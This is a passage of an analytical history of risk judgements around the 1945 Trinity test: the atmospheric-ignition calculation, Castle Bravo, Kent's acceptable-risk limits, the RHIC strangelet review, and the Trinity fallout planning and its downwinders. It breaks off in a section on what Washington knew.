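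A claim of impossibility sets P(X | A) to zero but doesn't change the second half of the formula. Extremely small figures have nearly the same effect. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes made at CERN's Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. No human argument is reliable enough for the difference between 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻²⁰ to matter.

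Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong roughly 1 or 2 per cent of the time, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. Neither figure applies directly to physics. Physicists may make fewer mistakes, but retractions also undercount errors because they miss any flaw that nobody notices. Still, it would be overconfident to put the chance of error in a single argument at one in a million.

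Ord and colleagues also separate an argument's theory, its model and its calculation, since any one of them can be wrong when the others are right. In LA-602, the theory covers tunnelling and radiation from electrons, which physicists understood well by 1946. The model assumes that the air is heated evenly and that only certain reactions matter, and the calculation is the arithmetic. If the theory had a 99.9 per cent chance of being adequate, and the model and the arithmetic 99 per cent each, the chance of at least one flaw would be about 2 per cent. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were least sure of the model, as shown by their mention of a "distant possibility" of another mode of burning.

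When a calculation puts the risk at almost nothing, correcting a flaw in it can hardly lower the estimate, even though flawed arguments in general can overstate a danger as easily as understate it.

Suppose that someone in July 1945 saw a one-in-a-hundred chance of a serious flaw in the wartime argument, because few people had checked it and nobody had measured the nitrogen reaction. Suppose they also saw a one-in-10,000 chance that the air would ignite if the argument was flawed. The risk of ignition would then be one in a million. These inputs are invented, and others would give a very different result, but they show how a careful person could accept every line of the calculation and still estimate a risk close to Compton's three in a million. To defend a much smaller figure, Bethe would have had to argue that a serious flaw was less likely, or that such a flaw was less likely to mean ignition.

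### Castle Bravo

A later forecast from the same laboratory suggests that serious flaws were not very rare. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. Los Alamos scientists had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons (million tons of TNT), but the bomb released 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*.

In the usual explanation, the designers supposedly failed to appreciate that lithium-7 in the fuel could supply tritium, which fuses readily with deuterium, just as the lighter isotope, lithium-6, does when a neutron hits it. A fast neutron breaks a lithium-7 nucleus into tritium and a helium nucleus and releases a slower neutron, which can make more tritium from lithium-6. Ord and colleagues use Bravo as their main example of a model that failed in the hard sciences, but they wrongly describe the neglected process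 as the "decay" of lithium-7, which is a stable isotope.

The explanation itself also seems to be wrong. Bates and Chadwick of Los Alamos call it false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (2024). They report that in calculations with the laboratory's modern computer codes, lithium-7 did not contribute very significantly to Bravo's yield, and that a colleague at Livermore got similar results with that laboratory's codes. Outsiders cannot rerun weapons codes, so they have to take this partly on trust. But Los Alamos had repeated the old explanation in its own internal documents, and had no obvious reason to abandon it and leave the cause unknown.

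The old story is right that the reaction turning lithium-7 into tritium was much more likely than physicists had thought, as they learned that spring. A Los Alamos paper published on the day of the test estimated the cross section for one route from lithium-7 to tritium at 0.05 barns. By July the laboratory's estimate for the whole reaction was 0.325 barns, close to the modern value of 0.302. But this does not explain the gap between the forecast and the actual yield. Bates and Chadwick suggest that the forecast may have misjudged how the bomb's materials behave under extreme pressure, and think the real reason may never be fully understood.

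This makes Bravo a better example of argument error than Ord and colleagues knew. Capable people with every reason to be careful got the yield wrong by a factor of more than two. Seventy years later, nobody knows for certain why, and for much of that time experts accepted an incorrect explanation.

However, Bravo's designers had also estimated the maximum possible yield, and the actual yield did not exceed it. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, an official history, write that 15 megatons was "not a total surprise". The designers sent the task force their maximum eleven days before the test. They did not expect the bomb to reach it, but thought safety planners should allow for it. The task force used maximum yields to protect people and the most probable yields to protect equipment. William Ogle, who led the task force's scientific group, had already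 told planners to keep aircraft far enough away for a yield above 15 megatons, which may have saved the crews.

The limit on the yield did not protect the islanders to the east. Fallout reached three inhabited atolls, and about 665 people received excessive doses of radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that this would have happened even at the predicted yield, because the height and spread of the cloud depend only weakly on the size of the explosion. A 7-megaton test the following month produced a cloud nearly as large. If they are right, the planners had a sound upper limit on the yield, but that limit could not show that the islanders would be safe from fallout.

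### Why the ignition argument was sturdier

LA-602 is more like the estimated maximum yield for Bravo than the forecast. A forecast must be neither too high nor too low, and a bomb's yield depends on many details of how it compresses and burns. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller only needed to show that one rate was larger than another, and they exaggerated the smaller one wherever they were unsure.

At the temperatures of a fission bomb, the Coulomb barrier slows nitrogen fusion by about a hundred powers of ten, so an error as large as Bravo's, or even one of a factor of a million, would make no practical difference to their result. Their safety factor fell to 1.6 at its lowest, but that figure is for air at 116 billion kelvin, far hotter than a fission bomb.

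Pessimistic assumptions do little to reduce P(not A), because people who exaggerate a danger can still make arithmetic mistakes or forget something. But such assumptions do reduce P(X | not A), because fewer mistakes are then big enough to matter. Trinity would have been dangerous only if a process nobody had thought of could get around the barrier and release a great deal of energy. A wrong cross section or a misplaced factor of ten would not have been enough.

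Ord and colleagues warn that conservative estimates are not enough, because choosing extreme values within a model does not help if the model leaves something out. LA-602 left out the production of carbon-14. This reaction added very little heat, but pessimistic assumptions about other reactions did not guard against the omission.

Several arguments that do not share weak points give better protection. Ord and colleagues give the example of a 2008 study by Steven Giddings and Mangano of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. Giddings and Mangano first argue that any such black hole would evaporate at once. If that is wrong, a stable black hole would probably keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would then have made charged ones that stopped inside the Earth long ago. If that is wrong too, any black hole that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that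 astronomers can still see.

The case against ignition rests on three arguments that depend on different inputs. The first compares heating with energy lost to radiation and depends on the nitrogen cross section. The second, that a bomb cannot heat enough air, depends on the energy of fission and the distance a fragment travels. The third covers a fire too large for its light to escape. It sets a limit on the trapped radiation using little more than the energy stored in nitrogen nuclei. For a bomb the size of Trinity, either of the first two arguments would have been enough to rule out ignition.

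If two arguments each have a one-in-a-hundred chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. But if there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake common to both, that shared mistake is ten times as likely as two separate flaws, and adding a third argument with the same weakness would hardly reduce the risk. The arguments in LA-602 came from the same three men, who shared an understanding of how hot air behaves, and secrecy kept most other physicists from reading them.

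*Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (Hatfield, 2022) applies two statistical methods that allow for each source of data being wrong or biased in ways nobody has noticed. In its case studies, the ordinary uncertainty roughly doubled, while the probability of extreme results rose by many orders of magnitude. Adding another independent source reduced that probability again, even when the new source was imprecise. Checks from outside the calculation are therefore worth having even if they are rough. For Trinity, the nearest thing to such a check was Bethe's observation in 1946 that stars contain the same elements as air and do not explode.

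The blog post *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* notes that Ord has criticised Trinity as reckless because the calculation could have been wrong, but it presents the episode as an admirable example of care. Both views have some merit. It was quite possible that the wartime argument contained a serious flaw, but extremely unlikely that it contained one that would have let the Trinity bomb ignite the air. The second judgement is safer to make now than it was in July 1945, because the margins it relies on are best documented in a 1946 report.

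### What risk would be acceptable?

Even a reliable estimate of the risk would not have settled whether to go ahead. Kent complains that physicists had hardly ever asked how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment can proceed. He starts from the expected number of deaths, the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill.

About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, and three in a million of them is about 7,000. On Kent's approach, accepting Compton's risk was therefore at least as bad as accepting the certain death of 7,000 people. Kent has two reasons for "at least". People are normally willing to pay to avoid a gamble, which is why they buy insurance at a price that leaves the insurer a profit. And a disaster that kills a great many people is at least as bad, per death, as one that kills a single person.

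The calculation also helps explain why three in a million can sound harmless. For any one person it is a small risk, the kind many people take without thinking. It seems less harmless when everyone on Earth takes it together and most have not been told.

Whether Compton's limit was reasonable depends largely on how much weight future generations are given. If only people then alive are counted, 7,000 expected deaths might have seemed tolerable by wartime standards. The Second World War killed more than 25,000 people a day on average, so a bomb that ended it even a day sooner could have saved more lives than that. But Kent roughly estimates that the end of humanity would prevent 10¹⁷ future lives, assuming that ten billion people live on Earth at any time, each for a hundred years, and that humanity would otherwise last another billion years. A three-in-a-million chance of that outcome is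 an expected loss of 300 billion lives, more than any plausible shortening of the war could have saved. Nothing in Buck's article suggests that Compton considered future generations.

Kent derives stricter limits from British rules on radioactive waste, which treat a yearly risk above about one in a million as unacceptable for an accident that would typically kill around five people. The world's population was six billion when Kent was writing, more than a billion times that death toll, so a consistent policy would require the yearly risk of killing everyone to be well below 10⁻¹⁵. Including future lives makes the loss ten million times larger and lowers the limit to 10⁻²². Compton's figure is about three billion times the 10⁻¹⁵ limit.

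It is very hard to see how a single calculation could meet even the looser limit. If an argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, a flaw would have to lead to disaster less than once in a trillion times to keep the risk below 10⁻¹⁵. Nobody in 1945 could have demonstrated that about the atmosphere. A calculation could have met a more lenient limit of 1,000 expected deaths, which Ord and colleagues use as an illustration for colliders. With 2.3 billion people at risk and a one-in-a-hundred chance of a flaw, a flaw would have to be fatal less than about once in 23,000 times, which is easy to believe given the size of the margins at bomb temperatures.

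### The Brookhaven review

Kent took up the subject because of a dispute about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, or RHIC, which Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing to open in 1999. RHIC smashes gold nuclei together, and some people worried that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter containing many particles called strange quarks. If strangelets could be stable and negatively charged, one might attract ordinary nuclei, convert them and grow until it had consumed the Earth. The physicist Frank Wilczek wrote that such a disaster was "not plausible", but questions about safety then spread through the media, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of collider risks.

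Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek and three other physicists to review the danger. In their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999), they first argued from theory that strangelets were probably unstable when small, would most likely have a positive charge, and would be about as hard to make in such a hot collision as an ice cube in a furnace. They then estimated that cosmic rays had caused some 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei on the Moon over about five billion years, compared with 2 × 10¹¹ collisions of gold nuclei in ten years at RHIC. The Moon has survived, although it should have produced about 10¹⁷ dangerous strangelets if RHIC were likely to produce one.

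This comparison assumes that a strangelet made on the Moon would survive as well as one made at RHIC. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so any strangelet it makes carries on at high speed and may break up in the lunar soil. In a collider the two beams meet head on, so a strangelet could come out almost at rest. When Busza and colleagues allowed for this and made other less favourable assumptions, the number of strangelets the Moon should have produced fell from 10¹⁷ to as few as 10,000. Kent quotes them as saying that this still left "a comfortable margin of error".

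It did not, and Kent later suggested how they might have gone wrong. If RHIC were certain to produce a dangerous strangelet, the Moon would have faced about 10,000 of them, and its chance of surviving would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. That is effectively zero, so the Moon's survival rules out certain disaster. If the chance of disaster at RHIC were instead one in 10,000, the Moon would have faced only one strangelet on average, with a 37 per cent chance of facing none. Its survival would then give little evidence against a risk of that size. With six billion people on Earth, a one-in-10,000 chance amounts to 600,000 expected deaths.

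A second group, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, made a similar mistake with a stronger result. They reasoned that strangelets made in space would end up in stars and destroy them, and they used the observed rate of exploding stars to put the risk from ten years of RHIC below 2 × 10⁻⁸. They concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. But over 50 million ten-year runs, a risk at their limit adds up to one expected catastrophe, so it would more likely than not destroy the Earth within that time. Even for the planned ten years, a risk at the limit meant 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubted that any government would approve a physics experiment certain to kill 120 people.

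All of these figures were upper bounds on the risk, and Kent thought the true risk was zero according to current theory. He objected to treating a bound as reassuring simply because the number looked small. If the bound is the only evidence, he argued, the right test is whether one would still go ahead knowing that the risk was exactly that large.

After Kent's criticisms, the Brookhaven committee removed its reassuring descriptions of the bounds and wrote that it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. The revised paper also shows how much the lunar argument depended on its assumptions. For gold nuclei at RHIC's full energy, under pessimistic assumptions about how strangelets would form, the upper limit on the probability of disaster was 1, which rules nothing out. Kent also pointed out in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that none of the committee's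 lunar bounds would hold if only collisions between nuclei as heavy as gold could produce strangelets that survived.

The committee still considered the theoretical arguments sufficient by themselves. Kent allows that this may be defensible, but Brookhaven had made a different argument in public. As he understood it, the government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the original version. He knew of no attempt to seek approval again. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the unrevised text.

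In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a further flaw in the safety case, which had relied on the Earth's survival without allowing for the selection effect. Their corrected limit, below 10⁻¹² a year, was lower than the earlier ones, so the mistake was harmless. But Ord and colleagues note that experts had missed it in a document on which the safety of the planet supposedly depended, and they count about 30 steps in the argument of Dar, De Rújula and Heinz. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of containing a mistake, more than a hundred thousand times the risk that the three had calculated.

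### Objections to Kent's limits

De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply such a small probability by the population of the world. Kent holds that any risk analysis must weigh how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. He cites the remark as a warning against automatically trusting the risk judgements of scientists whom institutions choose to argue that their experiments are safe.

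A better objection is that Kent counts the possible harm from taking a risk and ignores the benefits. He partly accepts this. Physics might one day lead to discoveries that save many lives, and even a small chance of that could outweigh a risk far above 10⁻¹⁵. He insists only that people who argue this way should admit, as Compton did by Buck's account, that they are taking a risk for the sake of a benefit, and should stop calling the risk negligible.

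Others have proposed comparing new dangers with natural ones. Kent puts the yearly chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹, and people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed treating any smaller risk as acceptable. Bethe made a similar argument in 1946, when he compared the remote chance of igniting the sea with the far greater danger of nuclear war. Kent replies that one danger does not justify adding another. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

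People may also value other things more than safety. Many take up dangerous sports, and Kent concedes one could argue that a species might reasonably prefer discovery to extreme caution. But people who take up dangerous sports choose the risk for themselves, and the people of 1945 had no say in Trinity.

The most serious difficulty is that limits like Kent's might forbid almost everything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how to respond to warnings of disaster, discusses this worry under the name "Pascal's mugging": if tiny probabilities count, anyone can block anything by describing a large enough catastrophe. Ord and colleagues consider the case of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world, but with no known mechanism, holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. This reasoning doesn't apply to atmospheric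 ignition, because nitrogen fusion was a plausible mechanism.

Kent thinks it is too early to give up on strict limits. He is confident that Brookhaven could have lowered its bounds considerably by doing more theoretical work and starting with cautious trial experiments. That is plausible for a collider, which can start gently, but less so for an atomic bomb, which needs a minimum amount of plutonium to explode. A limit of 10⁻¹⁵ would probably have ruled out Trinity however well the physicists had done their work.

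Kent's proposals about procedure are easier to accept than his numbers. He wants the acceptable risk agreed before anyone knows the result of the calculation, and he wants people with no stake in the experiment to take part in the debate. If Buck's story is accurate, Compton had a limit in mind before he saw the result, but he was one of the people in charge of building the bomb.

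## How did the fallout precautions at the same test fare under the deadline?

Kent wanted people to agree on an acceptable risk before anyone knew the result. The doctors at Trinity did roughly that for fallout, the radioactive dust that falls after a nuclear explosion. But they all worked for the project, and they settled the limits only two days before the test, when the date was almost fixed. Fallout was also a much more likely danger than ignition, and two Los Alamos scientists had warned of it in writing a month earlier.

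### What the planners knew

An explosion near the ground sucks up soil. Radioactive fragments of split nuclei condense on the grains, and the wind carries the dust away. Coarse grains fall within minutes, while the finest can stay up for weeks and spread thinly. Rain can bring a lot of dust down at once in one place.

Doctors in 1945 measured radiation exposure in roentgens (R). The official limit was 0.1 R a day. Several hundred roentgens over the whole body in a short time can kill.

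On 7 May 1945 Los Alamos scientists rehearsed the test by blowing up about 100 tons of TNT at the site. They had threaded the pile with tubes of radioactive solution to see where the material went. Louis Hempelmann, the doctor in charge of radiation safety, estimated that 98 per cent of the material went up with the smoke, which soon reached 15,000 feet. Carr quotes his later conclusion that very little of it was likely ever to reach the ground.

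Other results from the rehearsal were more worrying. The physicist Herbert Anderson measured how much radioactivity grains of each size carried, and on 16 June his colleagues Hirschfelder and Magee (1945) used his figures in *Danger from Active Material Falling from Cloud* to predict where the dust from the real bomb would land. They assumed that it would rise to 12,000 feet and drift at 30 miles an hour. Grains about a tenth of a millimetre across, which carried 18 per cent of the radioactivity, would then land 17.5 to 71 miles downwind, between 35 minutes and two hours 22 minutes after the explosion. If they fell in a strip three miles wide, people there would receive 7/T roentgens an hour, where T is the number of hours since the explosion, or about 22 roentgens in the first day.

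They warned of a "definite danger" that towns near the site would need evacuating. As a remedy, they proposed filling the area of the future crater with crushed rock and thin concrete, and spraying the ground around it with some 750,000 gallons of oil. Nobody carried out the proposal. Reines (1947), in *Spread of Radioactive Contamination from a Tower-Burst Atomic Bomb*, wrote that the planners had made no attempt to keep the dust down, and called the results "a cause for alarm".

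Oppenheimer and Bethe were both on the June memo's distribution list. Eleven days later, Oppenheimer wrote to Groves that even on extreme assumptions no community would receive "lethal or serious doses of radiation". That was compatible with the memo, since 22 R rarely makes anyone ill straight away. But he added that, in his opinion, nobody outside project-controlled land would be measurably exposed, and the memo had predicted that some people would be.

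Hirschfelder later recalled that "very few people believed us", according to the National Security Archive. On 6 July he and Magee sent the test director, Kenneth Bainbridge, another memo, which Carr lists as "Improbability of Danger from Active Material Falling From Cloud". They may have found a mistake in their first calculation or given way to colleagues who disliked it.

### The limits and the evacuation plan

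James Nolan, an army doctor and Hempelmann's deputy, wrote the first safety plan and took it to Groves in June. Nolan recalled years later that Groves asked, "What's the matter with you, are you a Hearst propagandist?", referring to the publisher of sensational newspapers. Groves wanted secrecy above all, and an evacuation would attract reporters. He accepted the plan only after Stafford Warren, the Manhattan Project's chief medical officer, intervened.

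Groves also wanted to avoid lawsuits, and this helped the doctors get their monitoring, since readings that could protect residents on the day could also help defend the government later. A Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory (1947) report on the medical group's work reproduces Hempelmann's instructions to the monitors, who were to keep signed notes in their own handwriting because a court would want the original data.

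On 14 July Hempelmann, Warren and Warren's deputy, Hymer Friedell, set the limit for two weeks' exposure at 75 R. That morning they and a few colleagues raised the evacuation threshold to a peak of 15 R an hour. The safety plan advised project staff to take no more than 5 R at one exposure, so ranchers could receive 15 times as much before anyone had to move them. The two limits had different purposes, since moving a family has its own risks and costs, but the staff at least knew they were being exposed.

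The hourly threshold did not reliably keep exposure within the two-week limit. Hirschfelder and Magee assumed that radiation from fallout was inversely proportional to the time since the explosion. On that rule, a peak of 15 R an hour one hour after the explosion adds up to about 87 R over two weeks, which is close to the limit. The same peak three hours after the explosion adds up to about 210 R, because the radiation is by then fading more slowly. Most inhabited places downwind were far enough away for the dust to take an hour or more to arrive.

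An army detachment of 144 men stood by with enough tents, food and water for 450 people for two days. Its commander's report lists 140 vehicles, a figure that Carr and the National Security Archive repeat. But the same report describes four platoons, each with nine vehicles carrying three men apiece, plus three jeeps and a radio vehicle, for a total of 40. The 140 is probably a mistake. As a cover story, officers would tell people that an ammunition dump containing gas shells had blown up and that they had to leave for 24 hours.

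Only Joseph Hoffman, the Cornell physicist who led the monitoring outside the site, could order an evacuation. Groves told the governor of New Mexico that one might be necessary, according to the Nuclear Museum, but nobody told the residents.

### Potsdam and the rain

The planners first aimed to fire the bomb on 4 July. In mid-June Oppenheimer moved the test to some time between 13 and 23 July. At the end of the month the organisers made 16 July the earliest date, even though forecasters expected better weather on the 18th and 19th, according to Maag and Rohrer (1996), in *Project Trinity, 1945-1946*. (If that forecast was more than two weeks old when the day came, it was worth little.)

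They chose the 16th because President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam to discuss postwar Europe and the war against Japan. Truman's advisers wanted him to know before the negotiations whether the United States had a working bomb. Groves ordered the test for that date, and Carr writes that it would not be postponed for any reason.

The deadline affected the doctors' work within days. Nolan's plan had assumed a fairly strong wind that would carry the cloud south of Carrizozo, the nearest sizeable town to the east. According to the medical group's history, the doctors realized in the last week of June that they could not count on this weather, because of "pressure" to test as soon as possible. They spent the next two weeks in what the history calls feverish activity, rewriting the monitoring plan to suit any wind.

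The planners had set the test for 4:00 a.m., when most people nearby would be asleep and so fewer would see the flash, but it rained that night. If they had fired on time, the rain would have washed much of the dust down on the surrounding country, but postponing the test to another day would have left Truman without an answer. Groves and Oppenheimer waited for the storm to pass. At about 4:45 the meteorologist, Jack Hubbard, predicted that conditions at 5:30 would be "possible but not ideal", and the bomb went off at about that time.

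Carr describes the delay as a sacrifice of secrecy for the sake of safety and international politics. That is fair but incomplete. Waiting an hour and a half avoided the worst case, a cloud rising through heavy rain, but it meant more people witnessed the test. It also let crews follow the cloud in daylight, without searchlights.

The delay did not bring the wind the doctors had asked for. The air was almost calm at the surface, and the cloud broke into three parts that drifted north, west and north-east. The delay also failed to keep the dust out of the rain, because more rain fell that evening on ranches to the north-east. It caused the people in charge little trouble, since Groves could still send the news to Potsdam the same day. It is unknown whether they would have tested in the rain or given up the date if the storm had lasted.

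Warren thought that waiting for the weather the doctors wanted would have been more dangerous. On 22 July he wrote to Nolan, "Boy what a narrow escape", and added that there would have been "a high mortality" if they had laid the dust down in a steady wind, as they had planned when Nolan left. He presumably meant that a steady wind would have dropped most of it along one narrow strip. If he was right, the pressure to fire early prevented a worse outcome. This doesn't vindicate the hurry, because nobody had chosen the light winds because they were safer, but it suggests that the original plan was dangerous too.

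### What happened downwind

At 8:30 a.m., three hours after the explosion, Magee measured 20 R an hour in a canyon about 20 miles north-east of the bomb, which was above the evacuation threshold. At 9:05 Hoffman recorded exactly 15 R an hour seven miles east of Bingham, a hamlet on the highway north of the site. He ordered no evacuation, because the highest readings were in places he and his colleagues believed were empty.

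William McElwreath, a security agent, found 6.5 R an hour nearer to Bingham and reported that this was dangerously close to the evacuation limit. That reading was less than half the limit set on 14 July, so he may have been using the older, lower limit.

The June warning had been about right for Bingham. Hirschfelder and Magee's formula gives 2.3 R an hour three hours after an explosion, and monitors there measured about 1.5 at that time. In the canyon, the measured rate was more than eight times the forecast. Two of their assumptions were badly wrong, with opposite effects on the forecast. They had expected the bomb to split 5 per cent of its plutonium, which would have released about a quarter of the actual energy. They had also expected a much lower cloud than the one Warren put at 50,000 to 70,000 feet, and the extra height helped to thin out the dust.

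Radio contact with the fallout monitors failed during the morning. One monitor, Arthur Breslow, had left his respirator behind and breathed through a slice of bread as he drove through the dust to find a working radio. Another told his colleagues that the monitoring was a waste of time. The evacuation detachment stood down at about 1 p.m.

The next day Friedell and Hempelmann found an adobe house about a mile from the hottest part of the canyon. An elderly couple named Ratliff lived there with their grandson, and army intelligence had left the house off its map. The doctors decided not to evacuate the family for the time being, and two days later they again decided that evacuation was unnecessary. Rain had carried some of the dust into the family's drinking water. Mr Ratliff later recalled that the ground and fence posts had looked frosted for several days.

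Finding the Ratliffs in time would probably have made no difference under the rules. Scientists later estimated an initial intensity of 7 R an hour, also less than half the threshold, at what was probably their house.

The table shows estimates that Los Alamos staff made of exposure over the two weeks after the test.

| Place | Estimated exposure over two weeks | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Bingham | 27 R at ground level, 8 R at chest height | Carr |
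| "Hot Canyon" | 139 R at ground level, 56 R at chest height | Carr |
| The Ratliffs | 47 R | National Security Archive |
| 120 miles downwind | 5 to 10 R | Reines |

The Ratliffs received less than the 75 R limit but more than 30 times the 1.4 R that the ordinary daily limit would have allowed. These figures cover only radiation from outside the body. The monitoring plan included no measurements of radioactive material that people breathed in, ate or drank.

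The monitors also missed other people. The National Security Archive notes that they took no readings near the Mescalero Apache Reservation or at Ruidoso, where girls at a summer camp were in the path of significant fallout. Exposure was most visible in cattle. Up to 600 showed signs of radiation burns, and the army bought 75 of the worst affected.

Five days after the test, Warren told Groves that the dust had been a very serious hazard over a band almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. He recommended holding any future test at a site with nobody living within 150 miles. The same data alarmed Reines, but in 1947 he still thought Trinity was as suitable a place as any for more tests, if someone rechecked the distances to populated areas.

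### How much harm did the fallout do?

In the months after the test, Los Alamos medical staff visited the Ratliffs and a few other families and judged them healthy but, according to the National Security Archive, overlooked other nearby families who had been exposed. A study of the Los Alamos records for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, finished in 2010, found that radiation in public areas had reached 10,000 times the level allowed today. NukeWatch's *Trinity Test* quotes the study's finding that residents "were neither warned" beforehand nor told of the hazards afterwards. The study drew no conclusion about illness because too little was known about what radioactive material people had taken into their bodies.

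The National Cancer Institute tried to fill that gap in 2020 with six papers that reconstructed doses and projected cancers. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the institute attributed to the fallout 9.7 per cent of thyroid cancers among people living in New Mexico in 1945, but only 0.3 per cent of all cancers in that group. The thyroid is affected most because it concentrates radioactive iodine. Five counties accounted for more than 70 per cent of the projected extra cases.

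Carr emphasises the institute's caution that "no firm estimates can be established". This limitation is real, but it does not rule out harm. An increase of 0.3 per cent would be far too small to detect in cancer statistics, but it could include many individual cases.

In the newest research, *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests*, Philippe, Alzner and colleagues (2026) estimate that Trinity's fallout reached 46 states within ten days, all of the contiguous United States except Washington and Oregon. They combined a model of how particles drift and settle with hour-by-hour reconstructions of the weather in July 1945. To test the effect of uncertain weather records, they ran the model with ten slightly different versions of the weather. Six gave 46 states and four gave 45. The results varied most at Albuquerque, the compared location closest to the test site,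 so the national estimate is more reliable than the local detail.

Philippe and colleagues warn that their fallout totals do not translate directly into health risk. Their comparison between counties is more useful. In the 2023 first version of their study, they found that 28 of New Mexico's 33 counties had received more fallout than some counties elsewhere whose residents could already claim federal compensation.

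That comparison is central to the case of the "downwinders", as people who lived in the path of the fallout call themselves. Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in 1990 for people harmed by nuclear testing and uranium mining, but it left out those who had lived downwind of the first test. The downwinders could argue that this was unfair by showing that the government paid people elsewhere who had received less fallout, without having to prove how many cancers Trinity had caused. They also object that the government exposed them without asking or warning them, then kept quiet while it studied their cattle.

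Carr gives a more favourable account. He calls the safety plan "reasonably thorough", though "somewhat lacking" in hindsight, and finds it both impressive and fortunate that the test went as safely as it did, given how little anyone knew about radiation and how little time there was. He also quotes Hempelmann, who said decades later that "we were just damn lucky". Carr is right that the doctors achieved a good deal in a few weeks. But ignorance is a weaker excuse than lack of time, because Hirschfelder and Magee had predicted the main danger in June and proposed a way to reduce it.

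The Senate passed a bill to include New Mexico, but in 2024 House Speaker Mike Johnson was blocking a vote on it. Congress extended the programme in July 2025 as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. People who lived in New Mexico for at least a year during the testing era and later developed one of a list of cancers can now claim $100,000, and surviving relatives can claim for those who have died. Claimants do not have to prove that the fallout caused the illness. Hempelmann had long before thought that a few people had probably received too much radiation, but that neither they nor the doctors could prove it, "so we just assumed we got away with it".

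## Why was the ignition review done despite the hurry, and could it have stopped the bomb?

The fallout plan at Trinity set a limit of 15 R an hour and named the man who could order an evacuation if the monitors measured that level. For atmospheric ignition, no known order made the test conditional on a calculation, set a standard for that calculation or gave anyone the job of judging it. So the ignition review was not a release gate, meaning a condition that somebody has to confirm before a dangerous step can go ahead. The closest thing to one was a condition that Arthur Compton remembered setting in 1942.

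### Compton's condition

In *Atomic Quest*, Compton wrote that he and Oppenheimer had agreed never to make the bombs unless the calculations showed firmly that they could not explode the air or the sea. This strict rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, and the work stops if they cannot meet it. It is also hard to reconcile with the other accounts. In Pearl Buck's, Compton accepted a small chance of disaster, and in Nautilus's, the two men concluded that they had to continue because of Germany while they worked out the risk. Perhaps they meant to keep designing the bomb and hold off only on building it. But Compton was writing fourteen years later and may have remembered a firmer agreement than they made.

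Compton could have enforced such a rule in the summer of 1942. Oppenheimer reported to him, and even Serber, working in Berkeley, was formally on the payroll of Compton's Chicago laboratory. Conant and Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed the government's wartime research, ranked above Compton, and President Roosevelt ranked above them. A year later Compton no longer controlled the bomb's design. By July 1945 the people who could have called off the test were Groves, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, and the new president, Harry Truman. Oppenheimer could probably have done so in practice, because Groves would have found it hard to overrule his chief scientist on a point of nuclear physics. There is no evidence that any of them adopted Compton's condition.

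Somebody also had to check whether the physicists had met the standard. Bethe told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations, so Compton probably took Oppenheimer's word for the result. That was natural in a secret project, but it meant relying on the man whose work he had threatened to stop.

Bethe believed that Compton was never fully reassured. If so, Compton let the work continue without being satisfied that it was safe, and even in 1942 the condition he had set did not determine whether it went ahead. However, Bethe inferred Compton's doubts from an interview that Compton gave long after the war, and Compton may have sounded more haunted in it than he had ever been.

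### Did Groves insist on zero?

Many people know the episode from the 2023 film *Oppenheimer*, in which Groves asks whether pushing the button might destroy the world. Oppenheimer tells him the chances are near zero, and Groves replies, "Zero would be nice." A Los Alamos National Laboratory article for moviegoers says a version of this conversation really happened, but it then describes the one between Teller and Bethe. Groves had no part in that conversation. Serber first met him when Groves came to Berkeley in October 1942, months after Bethe had given his answer. No known document records Groves demanding zero risk or naming a level of risk he would accept.

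Groves certainly knew of the ignition idea by the eve of the test, because Fermi was offering bets on it, but the bets seem to have worried him only because of their effect on morale. According to PeaceVoice's *Trinity Bomb Test*, which takes the story from Daniel Ellsberg's book *The Doomsday Machine*, Groves also prepared for a smaller disaster by drafting a press release in case the explosion killed Oppenheimer, his chief scientist, and the other observers. He was therefore not insisting on zero risk.

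Later in 1945, Richard Russell of Georgia asked Groves in the Senate about newspaper reports that exploding a large number of atomic bombs might turn the world into a "new star". JF Ptak Science Books (2019), a bookseller's blog, describes Groves's reply as brusque. Groves may have had good grounds for it, but there is no record that anyone had explained the calculation to him.

### What did Washington know?

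Ellsberg's main complaint is that the scientists decided on their own. He told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Daniel Ellsberg on the creation of nuclear doomsday machines*, that there was no evidence that anyone at a high level in Washington had heard of a real chance of ignition, and said Truman almost certainly had not.

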